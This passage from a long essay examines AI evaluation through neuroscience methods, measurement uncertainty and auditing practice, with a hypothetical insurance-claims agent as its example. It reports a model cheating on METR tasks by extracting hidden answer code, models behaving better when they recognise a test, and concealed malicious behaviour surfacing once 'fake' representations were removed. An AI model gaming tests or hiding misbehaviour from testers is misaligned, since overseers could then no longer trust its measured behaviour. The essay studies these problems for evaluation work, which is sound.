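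The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the two percentages. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People saw the puzzles only as images, so nobody knows whether they would take numerical shortcuts if they saw numbers. A stated rule may differ from the process that produced the answer, though the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer ones, but an evaluator can use the method on any model that will state its reasons.

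Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, also examined models' internal activity. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, partly because models may have trained on the originals, which have been public since 2023. Their best model got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but it solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models' internal activity grouped puzzles mainly by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, even across different concepts. This pattern, which scores alone could not have revealed, suggests that the models formed general ideas, though different ones from those the benchmark's designers had in mind.

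### From recording to intervention

Finding a pattern in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans, so they change the brain's activity as well as recording it. Researchers have very similar methods for neural networks.

| In neuroscience | In a neural network | Test on the insurance agent | What a positive result supports |
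|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Probing: predict a fact from internal activity | Predict whether a policy has expired | The information is present |
| Lesion | Ablation: remove a component or pattern | Remove the "expired" pattern and see whether the agent pays claims on expired policies | The agent needs the pattern |
| Stimulation | Steering: add or strengthen a pattern | Add the pattern to a valid policy and see whether the agent refuses the claim | The pattern can cause a refusal |

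*Behavioral and Mechanistic*, a blog post by a red-teamer at Amazon, warns that recording from many units can produce false alarms. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found 16 spots of "significant" activity because they had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons. Similarly, a researcher who tests 100,000 units of a network at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 5,000 false alarms. As an example of stimulation, the post describes how Anthropic researchers found a pattern in one of their models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then recommended spending money on bridge tolls in unrelated conversations.

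Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation when they want to know whether two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. Suppose the insurance agent answers 90% of questions about clauses and 90% of payment calculations correctly. Researchers disable one component, A, and the agent's score on clauses falls to 60% while its score on calculations stays at 89%. This is a single dissociation, and both tasks may still use component A if the questions about clauses are just easier to disrupt. If disabling a second component, B, reduces the calculation score to 55% and leaves the clause score at 88%, that explanation no longer works, because each task was almost unaffected by the change that impaired the other. The insurer would then have some reason to test the two abilities separately rather than infer one from the other.

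### Swapping a spider for an ant

A recent example of such work draws on global workspace theory, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and a piece of information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude models. They measured how a small change in a model's internal state would affect what the model says next or later:

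J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

h_ℓ,t is the internal state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the state in the last layer at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and 1,000 texts. Averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from the effects of any one text. The researchers used this average to assign each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the internal state. They call the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions the "J-space".

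One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" showed up in the J-space, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this made the answer that fit the new word the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

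As a control, Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into parts inside and outside the J-space, and gave both the same strength. Swapping the inside part put the substituted concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. The size of the disturbance alone therefore can't explain the effect.

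Another experiment produced a dissociation. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a question about the passage. It then reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. This is a single dissociation, so continuing a text may just be harder to disrupt, perhaps because the model can still copy Spanish words from the passage. A double dissociation would also need an intervention that made the model continue in French while correctly reporting that the passage was in Spanish.

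The method finds only concepts that the model can express as a single word or part of a word, and the researchers were studying their own company's models. The work has received some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, explain in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the Anthropic report was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders would need to repeat the main experiments on models from other developers to show how general the result is.

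### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and treated three video games as its behaviours. Then they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

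Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" as evidence of a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each transistor does a small part of some simple operation, such as addition, that one game happens to need at that point. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation, although neither has a function specific to one game. Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative, because some appeared to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it.

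Complete access to a system isn't enough to explain how it works. Neural networks are arguably much easier to study than brains, because researchers can observe every unit at once and alter any connection, as Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip and still didn't learn how it worked.

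Lindsay's more useful suggestion is that researchers with this access should use an explanation to predict the effect of a new experiment, and count the method as successful only if the prediction comes true. The "Donkey Kong transistor" would probably fail this test as soon as somebody tried more games. The work on Claude does better, though not perfectly. If the model really uses one representation of France for many purposes, swapping it for China should change the capital, language and continent it gives. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps, with countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with, so the explanation seems to hold for some concepts and not yet for others.

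Many evaluators have no such access. *Behavioral and Mechanistic* notes that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have to rely on behaviour when they can reach a company's model only through its public interface. The insurer is in the same position if it rents its agent from a supplier.

### When cheating changes the score

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

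The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. The last column of the table applies the same three rules to the insurance agent, as if it had copied 30 of its 328 correct decisions from an answer key left in its files.

| Cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Insurance agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 74.5% |
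| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 80.5% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | 82% |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven full working weeks. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's correction to its curve-fitting software in March changed recent estimates by up to 20%. The gap is so large because the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative ones.

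Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may underrate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing mark. Excluding these attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. An experimenter would close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, and if the model then solved them, that would show it had been able to do so all along.

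METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its cheating.

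### When a model knows that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a similar problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Such a rise can make a model look safer even if its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. As awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, the misbehaviour testers saw would fall from 9.8% of cases to 7.9%, and they might conclude that the training had improved the model.

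A fall much larger than two points would need another explanation, which could include awareness that the testers missed. If they count only the cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, they will miss those in which it notices the test but doesn't write about it. The measured rate of awareness could also rise because the model mentions its suspicions more often, even if it has them no more often than before.

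Access to the model's internal state helps here. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during some safety tests, even when the model's output mentioned nothing similar. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This is good evidence that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, but the experiment needs a control. Removing any active concept might disturb a model's judgement, so testers should also remove unrelated concepts of the same strength and check that behaviour stays the same. Without internal access, the insurer could still compare the agent's decisions on test files with its decisions on live appeals that a person reviews before any letter goes out.

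### Neuroscience or training in experiments?

Little of this requires knowledge of the brain. Pfungst explained Clever Hans's behaviour without examining the horse's brain, and the infant researchers used only a bouncing puppet. *Behavioral and Mechanistic* points out that pharmacologists and behavioural geneticists work the same way as neuropsychologists. They observe an effect, guess at its cause, intervene and observe again. The microprocessor study suggests that somebody who knows the standard tools of neuroscience but doesn't test the explanations they produce could be confidently wrong.

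Neuroscientists have some advantages. Global workspace theory gave Gurnee and colleagues a reason to look for tasks that the swap should not affect, as well as tasks it should, and many experimenters forget the first kind. Neuroscientists also have long experience with misleading results from lesions and scans. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) count interpretability methods inspired by neuroscience as a form of assurance, but acknowledge that many of the proposals they survey for using neuroscience in AI safety are in "embryonic form". Nobody seems to have compared evaluations by neuroscientists with those by other experimental scientists.

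On this evidence, most of the advantage comes from training in controlled experiments, which several sciences provide. An employer could show candidates a surprising result, ask what else might explain it, and see whether they can design a test to distinguish between the explanations. A background in neuroscience should count for more on a team that can examine the model's internals. The insurer probably can't, but it can still remove the payment references from its files. If the agent's score then falls from 82% to 60%, the insurer should not buy it, even if nobody finds out which part of the network used the references.

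## Controlling measurement error: physics and metrology

Suppose the insurer hires two firms to test the same agent on the same 400 appeals, and one reports 82% while the other reports 74%. The cases were the same, but the firms may have worded the prompt differently or given the agent different tools, or one may have used a stricter judge. Experimental physicists spend much of their time looking for causes like these, and metrology, the science of measurement, has standard methods for dealing with them.

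### The ideas behind a measurement

The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. "The agent's accuracy" is too vague to be one. A usable measurand would be the share of next year's appeals under these 40 policies in which the current version of the agent, with the insurer's prompt and tools, reaches the same outcome as a panel of adjusters would.

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a reference of known value, as when a shopkeeper checks a scale with a one-kilogram weight. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a result is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised standard, with an uncertainty stated at each link. The insurer could calibrate a model judge against adjusters' labels, and the adjusters against an ombudsman's rulings. The chain ends there because appeals have no equivalent of the standard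 weights that national laboratories keep.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a measurement in the same way. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the people, equipment or methods change. A test can be repeatable without being reproducible. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that one judge's results varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three settings for the randomness of its output. But for one pairing of judge and tested model, changing the format of the judge's prompt shifted the results by more than five points. The effect differed for a second pairing, so an evaluator can't assume that five points is typical.

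Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so a judge that is too lenient will be just as lenient after ten runs. The best way to find a systematic error is to measure the same thing by a different method, as the insurer does when adjusters check the judge's verdicts.

### An uncertainty budget for the insurance agent

An uncertainty budget lists the known sources of uncertainty in a result and combines them. Each source has a standard uncertainty, which is its size expressed as a standard deviation. If the sources are independent, so that the error from one is unrelated to the errors from the others, their variances add up:

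u = √(Σuᵢ²)

NIST calls this the "root-sum-of-squares" method. Suppose the insurer wants to know how well the agent decides appeals under any reasonable set-up. The testers reword the prompt in several ways and take the standard deviation of the resulting scores. They then do the same for the agent's tools and scaffolding, and for the choice of judge. The contributions below are invented, apart from the sampling error calculated earlier.

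| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | Squared | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 400 cases | 1.9 | 3.61 | 12% |
| Prompt wording | 2.5 | 6.25 | 21% |
| Tools and scaffolding | 4.0 | 16.00 | 54% |
| Model judge | 2.0 | 4.00 | 13% |
| Combined | 5.5 | 29.86 | 100% |

The 95% interval around 82% is now about ±10.7 points instead of ±3.8. If the insurer paid for 1,600 cases instead of 400, the combined uncertainty would fall only from 5.5 to 5.2 points, and even an unlimited number of cases would leave it at 5.1. Halving the contribution from tools and scaffolding would reduce it to 4.2.

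The errors may not be independent. A prompt that tells the agent to search the claims database first will do badly with a poor search tool, so the errors from prompt wording and tools may be correlated. NIST's full formula includes a covariance term for this. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the total would rise to 6.3 points. The sampling figure of 1.9 is also calculated without any correlation between cases under the same policy, which would make it larger.

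A budget also depends on the measurand. If the insurer will use one prompt and one set of tools, and the testers use the same ones, the two largest lines disappear. The combined uncertainty falls to 2.8 points, and testing more cases becomes useful again.

Testers should correct for known biases before adding up the uncertainties. NIST assumes that the person measuring has done this for every recognised systematic effect, and includes only the uncertainty of the correction in the sum. If a lenient judge makes the score six points too high, as in the earlier example, the testers should subtract six points. Adding the six points to the uncertainty budget instead would widen the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value.

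Similar budgets for real tests show that the largest source of error varies from test to test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that terms involving the judge made up about 73% of the variance on a safety benchmark, while prompt wording alone made up less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%, so adding questions was the right way to spend money there. In Messing's safety test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The gap in the invented budget is similar, with 1.9 being 65% smaller than 5.5.

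Findings differ on how much judges affect scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in strictness between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in one benchmark's scores at the default settings. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that collecting new answers from the tested model added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rescoring the same answers. This difference may be partly because the second benchmark used the same three judges throughout, so rescoring measured how consistent that panel was, not how much scores would change with a different panel.

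Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before spending on the full test. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

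### Hiding the result from the analyst

An uncertainty budget doesn't cover the analysts' own expectations. People tend to search for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop when it looks right. To prevent this, particle physicists use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have fixed every choice in the analysis. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency. The physicists needed that frequency to calculate the final result, and they learned it only after agreeing on the analysis.

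Testers of the insurance agent face the same temptation when they decide which runs to throw out. Suppose the claims database briefly failed in 80 of the 400 cases, and the agent still got 64 of them right. A tester who reads only the transcripts of wrong decisions will find the 16 wrong ones, blame the database and exclude them, which raises the score from 82% to 85.4%. Excluding all 80 affected cases gives 82.5%. The difference is about as large as the agent's lead over the insurer's staff.

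The harness could blind this step by hiding whether each decision was right while reviewers mark the invalid runs. If the testers are comparing two agents, a colleague could also hide which is which. Blinding won't reveal a wrong answer key, and it is unsuitable for some safety tests. If a red-teamer finds that the agent can make unauthorised payments, the insurer needs to know immediately.

### Several laboratories, one model

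Metrologists also compare laboratories by having each one measure the same object, such as a steel block of fixed length. Each laboratory uses its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty without seeing the others' results. The organiser can then compare any two of them:

(x₁ − x₂)/√(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. A ratio well above 2 suggests that at least one laboratory has missed a source of error, or that the laboratories measured different things. Open AI models are convenient for such comparisons because each laboratory can have an identical copy.

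The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tried something similar in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results. The tests included GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems discussed earlier, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. SQuAD2.0's F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives.

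| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | SQuAD2.0 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The three institutes' first results on GSM8K differed by more than five points, although all of them gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. They shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how long a response it allowed. The software was the measuring instrument here, and an institute might not have noticed the faults in its own without the others' results.

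The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, about 19 times their combined margin, because the American team deliberately spent more time improving its prompt. It measured the model's performance with a tuned prompt, while the British team measured performance with simple instructions, so both figures could be right. A reader who saw only "73.3% ± 0.4" would not know that another competent laboratory could get 82.7%.

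The exercise was less strict than a metrological comparison. The teams met every week and debugged together after seeing that their results differed, so their later agreement on GSM8K is weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance, which would reduce this problem.

A third exercise, described in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered AI agents. In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and varied the settings. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. This is some evidence against the 4.0 points that the invented budget assigns to tools and scaffolding, but the changes were mild. For example, when the testers removed the Python tool, the agents ran Python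 through the command line instead. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, also acknowledges limited statistical power and a small number of variations.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced one model's success. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI names Model F in its summary, so anyone relying on the summary alone might adjust the wrong model. The testers also found faults in the tasks. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts at that task to fail. In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, two models used as judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases.

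The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators who want comparable results should consider both the settings used to generate a model's outputs and the criteria for scoring them.

### What physicists say they bring

Physicists who recruit colleagues into AI safety research say that physicists are good at building simple models of complicated systems, deciding which details to ignore, and moving between theory, experiment and simulation. They also cite physicists' experience with scaling relations, which describe how one quantity changes as another grows. AI researchers already use these relations to predict how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power.

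For the insurance agent, such a relation might use only the length of the file. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of 10-page files, 20% of 20-page files and 40% of 40-page files. The error rate doubles whenever the length doubles, which is a useful warning about long files. But the same relation gives an error rate of 80% at 80 pages, although an agent that tossed a coin would be wrong only about half the time. The relation must therefore stop holding at some length, and the testers need some long files to find out where.

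Cozmin Ududec, the physicist who leads the UK Institute's science of evaluation team, works on questions of this kind. His MATS profile lists statistical models that predict performance from characteristics of the task and the AI model, and methods for predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold. He is also interested in giving models hints to estimate how far they are from solving a task unaided. The insurer could tell the agent which clause applies, and if the agent then decides correctly, its main weakness is finding the clause. A psychometrician could do much of this work too, since item response theory also predicts success from the properties of tasks and test-takers.

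Physicists are also used to suspecting their instruments before believing a surprising result. The faulty answer extraction and the wrong file name show why evaluators need this habit, but good software testers have it too.

### No units and too many dimensions

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a formal theory of measurement for AI evaluation, but says methods from physics don't transfer easily. Lengths can be added together, but nobody knows how to combine an AI system's capability, fairness and robustness, or even how to define them fully. An AI system can also change between measurements. Evaluators have to infer most of what interests them from indirect signs, and a system that does well in one setting may fail in another.

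The comparison between AI systems and aircraft, made in the debate over a "science of evals", has a related problem. Engineers can describe an aircraft's operating conditions with a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, and test it at the extremes. The conditions in which people use a language model vary in far too many ways to be described like this. An appeal can be long, angry, badly translated, fraudulent or all of these at once, and testing the agent on extreme cases would not establish a limit on its errors in the cases between them. Supporters replied that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation.

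Measurements can be comparable even without units. Engineers measure the hardness of steel by pressing a standard tip into it with a fixed force and recording the depth. The resulting number is meaningful only in relation to that procedure, but laboratories that follow it get comparable results. A benchmark score could work the same way if evaluators fixed the prompt, tools, time limit and scoring rule. They could account for changing systems by recording the exact version tested and running regression tests after each change. But the insurer couldn't predict how customers will fare from a reproducible score alone, just as an engineer can't predict how long a part will last from its hardness alone.

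Physics-style bounds are less realistic. The insurer can make the test more representative by restricting the agent to 40 policies and short files, but it still can't guarantee a maximum error rate for every letter a customer might write.

Physicists have a good claim to help design evaluations, though not an exclusive one. Messing's work, the closest thing to an uncertainty budget for AI, is based on generalizability theory, which comes from psychometrics. Perrier would use metrology for physical signals from hardware and methods closer to psychometrics for behaviour. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include two people from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, proposes a community that combines measurement science with machine learning and the social and behavioural sciences. Keller and colleagues work at one of the world's leading metrology institutes,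 but they still list as an open question how to identify and quantify the sources of uncertainty in an AI evaluation.

A metrologist would be most useful to the insurer before it signs a contract. The insurer could give two firms the same 40 appeals. Each firm would build its own harness and report a score with a full uncertainty budget before seeing the other's result. If the scores differed by more than the budgets allow, the insurer would know that the firms had missed something, and could find the cause before paying for the other 360 cases.

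## Giving an independent opinion: the auditing profession

Suppose both firms put the agent's score at about 82%. The insurer's directors can't check the harness or the statistics, and its customers will never see them. Both groups need someone competent and independent to tell them whether they can rely on the result. Accountants have long sold this service, mainly by auditing company accounts. They also offer it for other subjects, such as carbon emissions, in what they call an assurance engagement.

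### How an assurance engagement works

An engagement has three parties: whoever is responsible for the subject matter, the people who will rely on the conclusion, and the practitioner who gives it. Here they could be the agent's supplier, the insurer's board and an assurance firm. Before accepting the work, the firm checks that it is independent of the supplier and has the necessary skills or can hire them.

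The parties then define the subject matter, for example "the current version of the agent, deciding appeals under these 40 policies with the insurer's prompt and tools". They also need criteria, the standards the firm will judge it by, such as "The agent matches a panel of adjusters at least as often as the insurer's own staff, who do so in 79% of appeals."

Next, the firm decides how large an error must be to change a reader's decision, a threshold auditors call materiality. A £20 mistake in a payment probably wouldn't change it, but refusing a valid £80,000 claim might. Auditors often give larger sums a higher chance of selection, because a simple random sample of 400 appeals could contain very few large claims.

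While gathering evidence, auditors are supposed to exercise professional scepticism, which means looking for signs that what they have been told is wrong. An auditor who wants to confirm a company's bank balance asks the bank. Similarly, the assurance firm should draw the appeals from the insurer's claims system instead of accepting 400 files from the supplier. It should also have its own adjusters decide a sample of the appeals again and rerun part of the test.

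The engagement ends with a signed, written conclusion. In an audit of accounts, a clean opinion means the accounts meet the criteria, and a qualified opinion means they do except in some stated respect. An adverse opinion means they don't, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide.

AI evaluators have begun to write conclusions of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of staff who used the model was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. This is close to an adverse opinion, but it concerns Anthropic's argument rather than the risk itself, since a conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is weak.

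### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and state the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the agent meets the criteria." For limited assurance, they do much less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't make sense. They report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the agent fails the criteria.

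The 400-case test can't support reasonable assurance that the agent is at least as good as the staff, because its 95% interval extends down to about 75% after accounting for the grouping of cases by policy. The firm would have to ask for a test that covers more policies or decline to give a positive opinion.

The firm might still be able to give limited assurance by interviewing the testers, comparing scores across policies and reading a few dozen transcripts. If it found nothing odd, it could truthfully report that nothing suggested a rate below 79%. But an agent whose true rate was exactly 79% would score 82% or more on this test about one time in five. A customer who sees that an auditor has "assured" the agent is unlikely to know this, so the report should give the interval as well as the conclusion.

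### Two kinds of expertise

Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, argues that the harder problem in building AI assurance is cultural and institutional. People in AI policy would have to engage with a professional literature that most technologists haven't read, and assurance professionals would have to learn technical evaluation instead of checking only whether a company followed its procedures. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes him and concludes that the necessary expertise is split between a community that understands independence, evidence and how to take responsibility for a written opinion, and another that understands how AI systems fail and how to detect those failures.

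Brown sells AI assurance and Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so both have an interest in concluding that the field needs building up. The split also isn't complete, as METR's review of Anthropic shows. But Brown is right that an outside auditor often can't run a repeatable test of a whole agent system, so it tests the components separately and then judges the whole "probably safe to use". That judgement may be too optimistic, because small error rates compound over a long task, as in the earlier 20-step example.

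Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Their process examines both a system's results and how people built and managed it. It includes interview questions for everyone from executives to affected communities, a rubric of good practice for each stage of development, and a report template based on business accounting. They applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the process was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. However, they assume that better processes lead to better systems and acknowledge that only long studies across many fields could confirm this.

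### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

An auditor of American company accounts tests them against Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, which the company can't rewrite. AI assurance has no equivalent. Chowdhury, whose firm Humane Intelligence evaluates AI systems for companies, told Fathom that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". One of her examples is an agent that decides insurance appeals, for which no ready-made benchmark exists. Criteria written for one client can suit that client well, but they make it hard to compare results between firms and give the client a chance to lower the standard. If the insurer's staff decide 79% of appeals correctly and the supplier proposes a criterion of 75%, the evaluator could give an accurate opinion that is useless to the customers.

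Accounts also describe a period that is over. A company's cash balance on 31 December won't change in January, but the supplier may update the agent the day after the firm signs its opinion. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would limit each finding to a particular version, setting and group of users, and require a new review when the version changes. This is honest but expensive if, as the paper reports, leading developers release models about every two months. The insurer could reduce the cost by paying for a full engagement once a year and rerunning the regression tests after each update. An agreed drop in the score would suspend the opinion.

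The third difference is access. Many countries give a company's auditor a legal right to see its books, but an AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. The organisation that uses a system may not be able to provide the missing information either. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own system, and failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely records. They recommend treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Financial auditors do much the same when they disclaim an opinion.

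### New York's hiring audits

New York City began requiring audits of automated hiring tools before the field was ready. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

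Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits for *Auditing Work*, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers found that people calling themselves auditors played four different roles. The researchers also criticised the law's premise that publishing results would be enough to stop employers from using biased tools.

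The study is based on sixteen interviews, so it can't show how often each problem occurred, and it dates from the law's early days. But most of the problems it describes came from the rules and from access to data. Better statistics would not have solved them, and an auditor who calculated every impact ratio correctly might still not have protected any applicants.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a different reason for caution, which is that the science was "too nascent" for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. The institute still considered independent tests valuable as a check on developers' claims. The paper dates from before February 2025, when the institute took its present name, but METR's failure to get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that part of the problem remains. An assurance firm may be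 able to support a claim such as "at least as accurate as our staff on these 40 policies" long before anyone can support the much broader claim that a system is safe.

### Who pays the auditor

An evaluator has a reason to please a client who pays for the evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the risky mortgages behind the securities failed.

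Shopping around can mislead buyers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an agent's true rate is 79%, and its supplier hires three firms, each of which tests it on ten appeals from each of 40 policies. By chance, the highest of the three scores would be about 82% on average. If the supplier publishes only that score, the insurer will think the agent is three points better than it is. Requiring suppliers to disclose every evaluation they commission would address this problem, but not deliberate leniency.

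Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, so financial auditing has never fully solved the problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of American public companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. The ban means auditors have less to lose by giving an unwelcome opinion and don't have to check their own work. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

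They would also go further than financial auditing does. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. They cite the body that oversees American auditors as a model, but its compulsory fees pay for oversight, and each company still hires its own auditor. Their proposal therefore has less precedent than the comparison suggests, and they acknowledge that many of the institutions it needs don't exist. Several of them also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which could benefit from such a fund.

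### Evaluators inside the companies

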